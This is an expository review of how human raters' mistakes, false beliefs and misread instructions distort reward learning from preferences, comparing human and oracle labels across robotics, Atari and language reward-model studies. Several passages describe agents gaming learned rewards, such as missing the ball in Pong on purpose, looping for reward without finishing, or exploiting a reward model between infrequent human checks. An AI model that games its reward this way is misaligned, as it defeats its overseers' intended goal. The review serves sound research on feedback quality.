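Christiano and colleagues set two tasks in the racing game Enduro. In one, the agent should pass as many cars as possible. In the other, it should stay level with the other cars. A rater who confused the two tasks would give the wrong label whenever one clip showed overtaking and the other showed the agent keeping pace. But both goals treat being overtaken as bad, so the same rater would still correctly mark down an agent that fell behind, and the mistake could go partly unnoticed.

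Wrong priorities matter only when the criteria conflict. A Hopper that falls over at once achieves neither distance nor height, so a rater marks it down whichever of the two they put first. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their robot comparisons from an untrained policy, and on clips like those the two readings may lead to the same label most of the time. The labels can then diverge later, once the robot is skilled enough to trade distance for height.

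Some instructions tell raters how to judge behavior over time. In the Reacher task, a robot arm should stay close to a red dot, and staying at a middling distance throughout is better than being close for a while and then far away. A rater who misses that second instruction may rate highly a clip in which the arm touches the dot and then drifts away. The resulting errors occur only on clips where the distance varies a lot.

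### False beliefs about the environment

A rater can also know the goal but be wrong about how to reach it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. In one clip the robot moves left, away from the treasure, and in another it takes two steps towards the treasure. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer the first clip. If the learning program uses the true map and assumes that the person does too, it infers that something on the left is valuable.

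In a corridor of ten cells, a robot starts in cell 3, the treasure is in cell 10, and each step gives a reward of −1. A rater who wants the robot to reach the treasure, but wrongly believes that the corridor wraps around, thinks the treasure is three steps away to the left and seven to the right. This rater considers a step left from cell 3 to be the best move, and a step right to waste two steps, the step itself and another to undo it. A reward model that reproduces these judgements exactly gives 0 for a step left and −2 for a step right in each of cells 1 to 4. An agent that maximises this reward walks to the left wall and pushes against it forever, because every attempt to leave lowers its total reward.

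Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, a learner can recover the goal from such choices if it models the rater's expectations about the future separately. A later section covers this approach.

It is less clear how much harm a small false belief can do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question for demonstrations, where people perform the task themselves instead of comparing clips. In the worst case, when actions are continuous, as with a steering wheel, the learner can infer a reward that is very far off even if the person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to what the learner assumes. However, the proof requires the person's behaviour to differ from that assumption at exactly the actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

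They also prove a more reassuring result. It requires behaviour to respond smoothly to the reward, in the sense that an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises doesn't become attractive again as it rises further. (The formal condition is that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters.) The expected squared error in those parameters is then at most

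$$\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's real behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ the behaviour that the learner assumes, and $c$ a constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged here over the situations the person encounters.

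For a false belief about the environment, this divergence is in turn at most $\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Delta_P$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest error in the person's beliefs about what an action leads to. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. Halving the error in the beliefs halves the bound, but the guarantee is weak for tasks with a long horizon, where $\gamma$ is close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000.

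In experiments, the reward error did grow gradually. Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators on three grids where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, and had the demonstrators underestimate this risk to varying degrees. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The closer the learner's model of these players was to their real behaviour, the smaller the error in the inferred landing site. Nobody has shown that the same bounds hold for comparisons, where a false belief can reverse a label.

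### A randomised trial of beliefs about slippery ground

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether people's feedback changes with their beliefs when the goal stays the same. All 211 participants helped plan routes for Elfie, an elf who has to cross a 6-by-12 grid of tiles and fetch a cookie without falling into a hole. Partway through, each participant read one of two randomly chosen texts. One described the ground as stable and the cliff edges as completely safe. The other warned of extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs.

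The texts described the ground but recommended no route, because the researchers wanted to change participants' beliefs, not just give them orders. Participants never saw Elfie walk, so they could not find out whether the text was true. The researchers also randomised the pictures, showing some participants dry grass and others ice and snow. Before showing the text, they recorded how dangerous each participant thought the edges were and what route the participant would draw unaided. They adjusted the results for both.

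The text should matter a great deal to anyone who wants the cookie. In the researchers' model of the game, each step loses 1 point, falling into a hole loses 100 and reaching the cookie earns 10. On slippery ground, a player on a tile next to a hole has a one-in-three chance of slipping into it, an expected loss of about 33 points. Extra steps lose at most 10 points in total, because the model discounts each step by 10% relative to the one before. Someone who believes the ground is slippery should therefore accept almost any detour around such tiles, while on stable ground a detour only wastes steps.

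After reading the text, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edges. They then gave three types of feedback in random order, on five scored maps each. They chose the better of two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles to interrupt a route and make Elfie plan a new one. For each type, the researchers scored how close the resulting routes were to good routes for slippery ground as opposed to stable ground.

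They used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the text into an indirect part that passes through the measured belief and a direct part that doesn't. The indirect part is the effect of the text on the belief multiplied by the effect of the belief on the feedback. In the table, beliefs and feedback are in standard deviations, and a negative effect of the text means that the safe text moved participants towards seeing the ground as stable, or towards the routes that suit stable ground:

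| Estimate | Grass pictures | Ice pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Text on belief | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Belief on feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect | −0.475 (p = 0.021) | −0.662 (p < 0.001) |

The indirect effect, averaged over both sets of pictures, was −0.460 (95% interval −0.649 to −0.283). It looked larger with grass than with ice, but the interval for the difference (−0.641 to 0.102) included zero. The researchers also found no significant difference between the three types of feedback. They conclude that a developer can't avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons, but a trial of this size could miss a modest difference.

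The direct and indirect parts add up to a shift of about one standard deviation in each setting. The measured belief accounts for a little over half of that shift with grass and a third with ice. Some of the rest may come from participants who did what they thought was expected of them after reading the text, and some may be belief that a single five-point rating didn't capture.

The split of the total effect into two parts is less certain than the total. The researchers randomised the text but couldn't randomise the belief, and naturally cautious people might both give higher danger ratings and choose longer routes. The baseline measurements reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. The overall effect of the text doesn't depend on the split, and it is large for a few sentences that didn't change the goal.

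The effect may be smaller in ordinary labelling work, because the two texts were starkly different and real misconceptions are usually subtler. The participants' average age was 20, and about 97% were affiliated with Arizona State University. Shaheen and colleagues also acknowledge that routes on dangerous ground may simply be harder to plan. Raters who watch the agent move might correct their beliefs, but a cautious rater may never let it try the move that would show the ground is safe.

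The trial also did not train a reward model on the feedback, so the effect on the learned reward has to be inferred from how such models work. If raters avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, a model that correctly represents the shortcut as safe may instead assign higher reward to longer routes.

### False beliefs about the agent

Raters' preferences also depend on how capable they think the agent is. A route past five cliff-edge tiles is fine for an agent that never falls. But an agent with a 5% chance of falling at each tile falls 23% of the time, so with a penalty of 100 points per fall it loses about 23 points on average. A detour of six extra steps loses 6 points. Raters who overestimate this agent prefer the shortcut even though the detour is better, and they make the opposite mistake when they underestimate a skilled agent.

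Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, model people's choices as depending partly on what they think the particular agent can do. In the usual models, a choice depends only on the rater's reward function, or on how valuable each action would be to an agent that acts perfectly from then on. The researchers also ask which beliefs would be best for raters to have, and prove an upper bound on how much the final policy can suffer when raters' actual beliefs differ from these. The bound is proportional to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\delta$ measures the mismatch and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the mismatch is multiplied by 100. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

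Dandekar and colleagues tested whether raters should assume a perfect agent. In a simulated grid world, they varied both how erratic the agent was and how erratic the simulated raters believed it to be. Assuming a perfect agent was often not the best choice, even though the aim of training is to produce a good one. An agent that will keep making mistakes needs a reward that steers it away from places where mistakes do a lot of harm.

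They also ran a study in which people compared clips of driving. The researchers first primed one group to think of the agent as a safe driver and another to think of it as an unsafe one. The two groups' preferences differed significantly (p = 0.015), but neither differed significantly from those of an unprimed group. The study therefore shows that a simple intervention can change raters' preferences by changing how they view the agent. It provides less evidence about what raters believe without priming, or how far those beliefs are from the truth.

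### Judging the outcome or the decision

Even a rater with the right goal and accurate beliefs may answer a different question from the one in the instructions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One clip ends with the car heading straight for the wall, before it crashes. In the other, the car avoids a crash with only a scrape. A rater judging what happens on screen would prefer the first clip, because nothing has gone wrong yet, while a rater judging the quality of the driving would prefer the second.

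Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge the outcome by picking the clip in which better things happen and considering only events they actually see. For the Atari games, they added that it doesn't matter how the agent got into its situation. A contractor who chooses the car that narrowly escaped is, strictly speaking, misreading the task.

The standard training method makes the same assumption as those instructions, since it adds up the reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues compare this sum, called the partial return, with regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards its goal, and in another it takes two steps directly away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but the regret is 0 for the first and 4 for the second, because the agent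 has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. When Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips from a grid world, regret predicted their choices better than partial return did.

Reward models can apparently learn to credit behaviour that usually leads to reward later, even without human raters. Christiano and colleagues suggest that their learned reward did so in a run with 1,400 labels from an oracle, which counts only the reward within the clip. Marklund and Van Roy take this remark as further evidence that people look beyond the clip, but the labels in that run did not come from people.

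Judging decisions instead of outcomes often does little damage. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, work out what the standard method learns from raters who judge by regret. It learns an approximation of the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best total reward obtainable from situation $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best total obtainable after first taking action $a$ there. The best action in any situation has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative one. If an agent treats these numbers as its reward, the highest total it can reach is zero, and it reaches zero only by choosing a best action every time. The policies that are optimal for the true reward are therefore optimal for this one too. Learning may even be easier, because the agent finds out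 immediately whether an action was a mistake.

In practice, the reward model only approximates the advantage, and small errors can accumulate. If the learned value of the best action is slightly above zero in several neighbouring situations, the agent can loop through them indefinitely, collecting reward without ever finishing the task. Knox and colleagues find that the harm depends on the highest total reward available from any such loop.

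The equivalence also requires raters to recognise the best decision. The rater in the corridor judged decisions too, and consistently, but used a false map. The action that looked best on that map got an advantage of zero, so the robot ended up pushing against a wall.

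## Human labels compared with oracle labels in experiments

To estimate how much rater errors hurt performance, researchers train the same system once on human labels and once on oracle labels, then compare how well the two agents do on the task's built-in reward. The oracle labels are computed from that same reward. The gap between the agents is only a rough measure of rater error, because it combines random mistakes with misreadings and includes cases where the built-in reward differs from what the instructions asked for. In those cases, a human label that disagrees with the oracle can be the better one.

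### The first comparisons

Christiano and colleagues compared human and oracle labels in 2017 on eight simulated robotics tasks. For each task they trained one agent on 700 human labels and others on 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels. The agent trained on human labels typically learned about as fast as one trained on 350 to 700 oracle labels, depending on the task, so a human label was worth between half an oracle label and a whole one. Human labels did clearly better than oracle labels on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the instruction to raters to put standing upright first helped the robot learn more than the bonus for it built into the task's reward.

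In most of seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human labels beat both the oracle labels and training on the true score. An untrained agent hardly ever overtakes a car by chance, so labels based only on the score give it little to learn from at first, while the human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

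Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall in the other games may be due to raters' mistakes, to inconsistency between contractors labelling the same run, and to their uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. The theory of random flips gives a rough idea of how many mistakes would explain the shortfall. If raters flip labels at a rate ε, each label is worth about $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a correct one. A flip rate of 11% would make 5,500 labels worth about 3,300 correct ones, and a rate of 15% would halve their value. Neither rate is implausible for people who spend three to five seconds on each pair.

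The comparison has several weaknesses. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the oracle results average five runs on the robotics tasks and three on Atari. Learned rewards made training less stable, so a single run could easily be far from the average. A researcher labelled two of the robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short, so those results don't show how well contractors' labels work. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor didn't follow the labelling schedule.

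The researchers also made it easier for human raters to do as well as the oracle. They removed the penalty for large joint forces from the robots' built-in rewards, because raters can't see forces in a clip. They told the Atari raters to play each game for five minutes before labelling, which is more preparation than a one-sentence description provides.

### Separating four causes of failure

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm and nine Atari games, and tried to find out why human labels sometimes gave worse results. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from up to 6,800 labels. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning supplied the human labels. In most games, human and oracle labels worked about equally well. Human labels were better only in Beamrider, a shooting game, and were clearly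 worse in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

Each of the four possible causes of failure that Ibarz and colleagues distinguished would leave different evidence:

| Cause | Possible with oracle labels? | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model fits the labels poorly | Yes | With oracle labels, the learned reward doesn't follow the game score |
| The agent fails to maximise the learned reward | Yes | The learned reward follows the score, but the agent still plays badly |
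| Raters mislabel pairs by accident | No | Adding random mistakes to oracle labels does similar damage |
| Raters apply a different reward from the game's | No | A gap remains that random mistakes can't explain |

Ibarz and colleagues checked the fit by plotting the learned reward against the game score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With a perfect fit, all the points would lie on a straight line. With oracle labels, the points lay reasonably close to a line in most games, especially over the longer stretches, so the researchers ruled out poor fit as the main problem.

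In Enduro, the agent played well even though the reward model fit individual labels poorly. The model's loss stayed at more than four times the lowest value the labels allowed. Points in the game accumulate continuously with speed, so a single point could decide the oracle's preference between two nearly identical clips. The reward model did not fit most of these preferences, but it learned the events that matter, such as crashes.

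Human labels also produced a well-aligned reward in Enduro. In Q\*bert and Hero, the reward model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions in short clips, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but it followed the score well over 1,000 steps. In Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, it did not follow the score. The human-label and oracle-label runs used the same networks and algorithm, which suggests that the raters caused the difference.

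Some of the difference between the human and oracle results may have come from the experiment's design. For the plots, Ibarz and colleagues used the most successful of three oracle runs but had only one human run per game. The oracle also labelled new clips after every 100,000 steps of training, while the contractors did so about every six hours, or once every 1.2 million steps. An agent that had found a way to exploit the learned reward could therefore continue for much longer before a person saw it.

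### Adding mistakes to oracle labels

To separate the effect of accidental mistakes from that of a difference in goals, Ibarz and colleagues added random mistakes to the oracle's labels and trained new agents. They estimated their human raters' mistake rate at 5% to 10%. At those rates the added mistakes did little harm in most games, so accidents can't explain much of what went wrong in Pong and Breakout, which leaves the difference in goals as the remaining possible explanation. In Montezuma's Revenge the added mistakes did serious damage, and they attribute the poor result with human labels there partly to accidents and partly to a different goal.

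Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, so most pairs of 1.7-second clips contain none and the correct label is a tie. In an invented example where only 50 of 1,000 pairs contain points, a rater who presses a wrong key on 5% of the other 950 creates about 48 false preferences, almost as many as there are real ones. If 500 of the 1,000 pairs contained points, the same error rate on the tied pairs would create only 25 false preferences against 500 real ones. An error rate that is harmless elsewhere can therefore ruin training in a game with few rewards. Points are equally rare in Private Eye, but the damage was less visible there, probably because agents trained this way already did badly on clean labels.

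The 5 to 10% range is hard to interpret because Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they distinguished mistakes from differences in goals. If they counted every label that contradicted the game score, the range includes deliberate choices, and the rate of real mistakes was lower. By the same formula as before, error rates of 5% and 10% would make a human label worth 81% and 64% of an oracle label, respectively. A 10% error rate would therefore account for nearly all of the 40% discount in the 2017 Atari results, though different contractors produced those labels.

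Labeling mistakes also made training less steady. Even though new labels arrived throughout training, some agents' scores dropped for a while as their predicted reward rose, and this happened more often when the labels were noisy.

### Misreading or deliberate shaping

In Pong and Breakout, the raters prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The agents learned to sometimes miss the ball on purpose, because the game then restarts with one that is easy to hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters marked down clips in which the explorer died, although the game's score doesn't penalise a lost life. The agent became passive, because staying still was the surest way to survive the game's traps.

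Ibarz and colleagues interpret this as reward shaping, which means rewarding a learner for intermediate steps before it can reach the goal. In support, they report that raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But this encouragement created what the researchers call "reward pits", in which an agent repeats the same fruitless behaviour because the learned reward for it is high.

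Two raters can choose the same Pong clip, one in which the agent hits the ball, for different reasons. One has misread the task and believes that the aim is to keep the ball in play. The other knows that points win the game but is shaping the agent on purpose, choosing the behaviour it should do more of even though the instructions ask in which clip better things happen.

A third explanation is that the contractors may have followed their instructions. Ibarz and colleagues say they instructed them as in the 2017 experiments, to judge only the outcome visible in the clips. The 2017 guide for Breakout starts with "hit the ball with the paddle" before mentioning breaking blocks. It also says that a clip in which the agent dies is "definitely bad". If the contractors of 2018 worked from the same text, those who rewarded hits in Breakout and punished deaths in Montezuma's Revenge were following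 instructions. The fault would then lie with whoever wrote the guide and then judged the agents by a score that measures something else.

The guide offers no such justification for Pong, where it mentions only getting the ball past the opponent and keeping it from passing one's own paddle. But many clips of under two seconds contain no point for either side, and in those a hit may be the only good play. Pairs with several hits in one clip and a point won in the other would be better evidence, because a rater who knows the goal and only wants to encourage a beginner should still choose the point. If raters preferred the hits in such pairs, misreading would be the better explanation, but the paper doesn't report results for these pairs separately.

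In Pong, an agent trained on oracle labels solved the game with very little feedback, while agents trained on human labels did much better with 6,800 labels than with 3,400. More labels can't raise the limit that raters' shared misreading of the task puts on performance, so at least part of the shortfall at 3,400 labels probably came from noise or too little data. There was only one run for each number of labels, so the improvement could also be luck.

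Shaping worked well in Enduro, and the upright posture that raters rewarded in Ant had a similar effect. Ibarz and colleagues think shaping probably also explains the good result in Beamrider. Its success seems to depend on whether the agent can keep collecting the extra reward without finishing the task. A robot has to stay upright to walk, and a car that keeps gaining on the one in front eventually passes it. In Pong, however, an agent can keep hitting the ball in an endless rally, and in Montezuma's Revenge it can avoid death by standing still.

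Like human teachers, raters can stop rewarding a learner's first steps once it has mastered them, but the reward model still trains on their old labels. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label for the whole run. In the Atari experiments of 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained only on the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would count for more. This may have limited the harm from labels that rewarded early steps, but nobody has tested it directly.

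### Fifty raters for every pair

The early experiments couldn't separate individual raters' errors from what people in general prefer. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, had 50 people judge every pair and used the most common answer as the label. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave roughly 280,000 answers. If raters independently mislabel 10% of the time, those mistakes practically never change the majority answer of 50 people, so this design removes most random error. The remaining differences from the oracle come mainly from disagreements that many raters share and from pairs too close to call.

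The three tasks used the same simulated two-legged robot, which had to stand, walk or run. Over ten rounds of feedback, the researchers trained each reward model on 1,000 labelled pairs. They sent out 200 pairs in each round, dropped those that most people couldn't judge, and trained on 100 of the rest. The last round came after 190,000 training steps, and the agents then continued to 500,000 steps with no new labels. The table shows their average return as a fraction of that of an agent trained on the true reward:

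| Training period | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 190,000 steps | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to 190,000 steps | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 steps | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 steps | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on human labels and agents trained on oracle labels performed equally well while feedback was still arriving. Afterwards, the agents trained on oracle labels did better on every task, and those trained on human labels hardly improved on the standing task. These results are averaged over ten random seeds, so they are much more reliable than the single runs with human labels from 2017 and 2018.

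At the start of training, human labels produced better results than oracle labels. All agents behave identically before the first feedback, so Metcalf and colleagues could compare the two kinds of label on the same clips. After 20,000 further steps, the agents trained on human labels had reached 0.66 on standing, 0.87 on walking and 1.01 on running, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for those trained on oracle labels. Yet the majority human label matched the oracle's on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

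The 58% match counts every tie the crowd recorded as a mismatch, because the oracle recorded none in that round. The crowd often recorded ties, so it reversed the oracle's preference on fewer than 42% of pairs. The ties may also explain why human labels did better. When two robots are flailing on the floor, the oracle picks whichever earned slightly more reward, and its label is the same as it would be for a large difference. A tie instead pushes the reward model to score the two clips about equally. In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, raters who recorded ties also did fairly well.

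Metcalf and colleagues' explanation for the later gap is that people find it harder to see which of two clips is better once the agent behaves almost correctly. Their data on rater agreement fit this only partly. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 over the ten rounds, but it should have fallen if the clips had simply become too similar to judge. On walking and running, ties were still about as common as clear preferences in the last round, so difficulty may partly explain the gap on those tasks.

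On the standing task, the raters' disagreement with the oracle doesn't seem to be random. Raters agreed with one another more than on any other task, and they gave fewer ties as training went on. Yet their labels matched the oracle's least often during training, and the final agent fell furthest behind the agent trained on oracle labels. The raters were probably applying a shared standard of their own. They may have misread the description, or the built-in reward may be a poor definition of standing well. The results don't show which explanation is right, because every agent was evaluated by the built-in reward.

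The walking task had a similar problem. The agent trained to walk on human labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground at times. The researchers had taken the walking instructions from the 2017 experiments. Like the Hopper instructions, these put moving to the right first and height second, so a rater who followed them had no reason to mark down a running robot.

Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether it helps to keep only the pairs on which raters agree. They trained on the 100 pairs from the first round with the highest agreement, on 100 random pairs, or on the 100 with the lowest agreement:

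| Pairs used for training | Return on standing | Return on walking | Return on running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement were the worst choice. The pairs with the highest agreement did worse than randomly chosen pairs on standing and walking, and their small lead on running was within the normal variation between runs. Raters tend to agree when one clip is obviously better, so selecting for high agreement probably leaves out the ties and close calls from which a reward model learns how large the differences are. The test was small, with only 173 usable pairs, so 27 of them were in both the highest and the lowest group.

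Most projects can't afford 50 raters per pair, so their labels will contain random errors that this experiment averaged out. When different people label different pairs, the labels also reflect disagreements between raters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* fitted reward models to crowd-sourced human labels by several methods, and none of the models predicted the labels well. The paper attributes this to differences in the raters' preferences, but careless labelling would produce much the same result.

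### When most human labels contradict the true reward

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme disagreement in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. They trained agents on existing human labels for Pen, a task in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen to a target position. The human labels contradicted the true reward on 60% of pairs in a dataset of human demonstrations and 55% of pairs in a dataset recorded from a program trained to imitate demonstrations.

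Random mistakes alone can't make more than half of the labels contradict the true reward, except by chance. If the raters' own judgements contradict the true reward on a share $d$ of pairs, the earlier formula for flips gives the share $c$ of recorded labels that contradict it: $c - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(d-\tfrac12)$. If the flip rate ε is below one half, $c$ can exceed one half only if $d$ does. Someone who answers every question by coin toss contradicts the true reward half the time, and more careful raters who share the intended goal do so less often. Flips also pull the rate towards 50%, so they would make a real disagreement look smaller. With 60% contradictions and a flip rate of 10%, the raters' own judgements would contradict the reward on 62.5% of pairs. Reversing every label would then make the dataset agree with the true reward more often.

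Yang and colleagues don't report how many labels these percentages summarise, so it is unclear how easily chance could produce them. With 100 labels, coin tossing would produce 60 or more contradictions about 3% of the time and 55 or more about 18% of the time. With 1,000 labels, even a 55% contradiction rate would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The contradiction rate also depends on how the analysis treats ties. Rewards in the Pen task are sparse, so the two segments in many pairs may earn equal or nearly equal rewards. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are exact ties and the analysis counts any preference between tied segments as a contradiction. Raters who guess at random would then contradict the reward on 60% of pairs, which is all of the tied pairs plus half of the others. The raters may also have judged something that the reward leaves out, such as how smoothly the hand moved. The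 percentages are therefore a good reason to suspect a systematic difference, but they don't establish one.

Agents trained on these labels still did reasonably well. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 on the human demonstrations and 89.0 on the imitations, while the weakest method they tested scored 4.5 and 14.4. These scores are weaker evidence for the labels than they seem, because an agent can also succeed at Pen by copying the recorded behaviour, and the training for this task included a term that encouraged copying.

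Yang and colleagues conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method's performance on Pen. To support this, they flipped oracle labels at random in a test on a simulated four-legged robot. Performance declined gradually up to a flip rate of 20%, and all the methods they compared did badly near 50%. But labels flipped half the time contain no information, while labels that contradict the reward 60% of the time may contain a lot of information about a different goal. The robot test therefore shows what happens when raters guess, which may not be what went wrong with the human labels for Pen.

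### Random labels in language reward models

Nobody has a true reward function for chatbot answers, so researchers can't make the same comparison with an oracle. They can instead take existing human labels as the baseline, corrupt some of them, and measure how much worse the reward model becomes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* did this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compared pairs of answers on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better).

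Its corruption rates are rates of random response. The experiment replaced a chosen share of the labels with a random draw from the seven levels. If a label originally favoured one answer, three of the seven possible draws favour the other answer, one is a tie, and three favour the same answer as before. Replacing half the labels thus reverses only 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. Counting a tie as half a reversal gives the equivalent flip rate in this table, which also shows the average scores on RewardBench and a second standard test, RM-Bench:

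| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Turned into ties | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32.1% | 10.7% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

More than half of the preferences at the 75% level were still correct, so the result is less impressive than it would be if 75% were a flip rate and the model had learned from mostly reversed labels. The paper describes performance at 25% as matching the clean baseline, which is true of RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score fell by almost four points.

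Differences of a few points may not mean much. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the model trained with 50% random labels scored 61.9% and the one with 75% scored 72.4%, although the extra noise is very unlikely to have helped. HelpSteer2's original labels already include human raters' mistakes, and the added flips combine with them. If the original labels had a flip rate of 10%, replacing a quarter of them with random labels would raise it to 20%.

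The paper's other test moved labels one level up or down the scale. Even with every label moved, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, slightly above the baseline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* calls this noise systematic and likens it to raters who consistently overstate or understate how strong their preferences are. But each label moved in a random direction, so the shifts tend to cancel out, and a shift of one level can never turn a preference into its opposite. The test didn't include the errors of raters who misread a task, which shift labels in a direction that depends on the answers, for example always towards the longer one.

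## Measuring mistakes and misunderstandings among raters

Ibarz and colleagues could not tell from their labels alone why raters rewarded hitting the ball in Pong. To find the reasons behind such labels, a developer has to build checks into the labelling work. Most of these checks detect random mistakes, but few detect a misreading of the task. The most popular check, agreement between raters, misses any misreading that the raters share.

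### Items with known answers

The most direct check is to mix in pairs whose correct label the developer already knows, often from an expert, and count how many each rater gets wrong. These gold items can reveal misreadings as well as slips because each rater's labels are checked against the intended reward. They can cover only a small part of the data, since raters would be unnecessary if the developer already knew every label.

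A misreading shows up only on pairs where it changes the label. In the Hopper example, a rater who puts height before distance still gives the intended label on every pair that includes clip D, in which the robot goes nowhere. Those pairs are tempting gold items because their answers are obvious, but they would not reveal this rater's misreading. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and reported interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Interviewees who used gold labels stressed checking that the labels represent the concept being measured, because unrepresentative ones miss the same problems every time.

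Estimating a rater's error rate also takes many gold items. A rater who errs 10% of the time will get two out of 20 wrong on average, but could easily get anywhere from none to four wrong.

### Agreement between raters

Agreement is popular because it requires no known answers. Suppose two raters apply the same reward, and each independently records the wrong choice at rate $e$. Their labels agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

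$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e).$$

An error rate of 10% therefore gives 82% agreement. Conversely, an agreement rate $a$ implies $e = \tfrac12\big(1-\sqrt{2a-1}\big)$, so 73% agreement implies an error rate of about 16%. The equation has a second solution, 84%, because two raters who are usually wrong also tend to agree with each other. Choosing the lower solution means assuming that raters are right more than half the time.

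Now suppose both raters also misread the task in the same way, and this reverses their judgement on 30% of pairs. They still agree on 82% of pairs, because the misreading reverses both raters' judgements on the same pairs. But only 66% of their labels now match the intended reward, because 90% match on the unaffected pairs and 10% match on the reversed ones. If the same number of wrong labels came from independent mistakes, the raters would agree on only 55% of pairs.

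Agreement between raters is often low. In the choice experiment described below, Wu found that participants matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF on 56.1% of pairs, while the dataset's researchers and annotators had agreed on 63%. If random mistakes were the only cause, these figures would imply error rates of about 33% and 25%. Few people choose the wrong response by accident that often, so much of the disagreement probably comes from pairs that are hard to tell apart and from raters applying different standards.

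Percentages of agreement also depend on how often raters would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters label the same items:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own overall share of each label but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both raters choose the first and second option equally often, $p_e$ is 50%, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0.64. If their errors are also independent, kappa equals $(1-2e)^2$, which is also the value of a noisy label relative to a correct one. Kappa no longer equals this value if the raters share a misreading.

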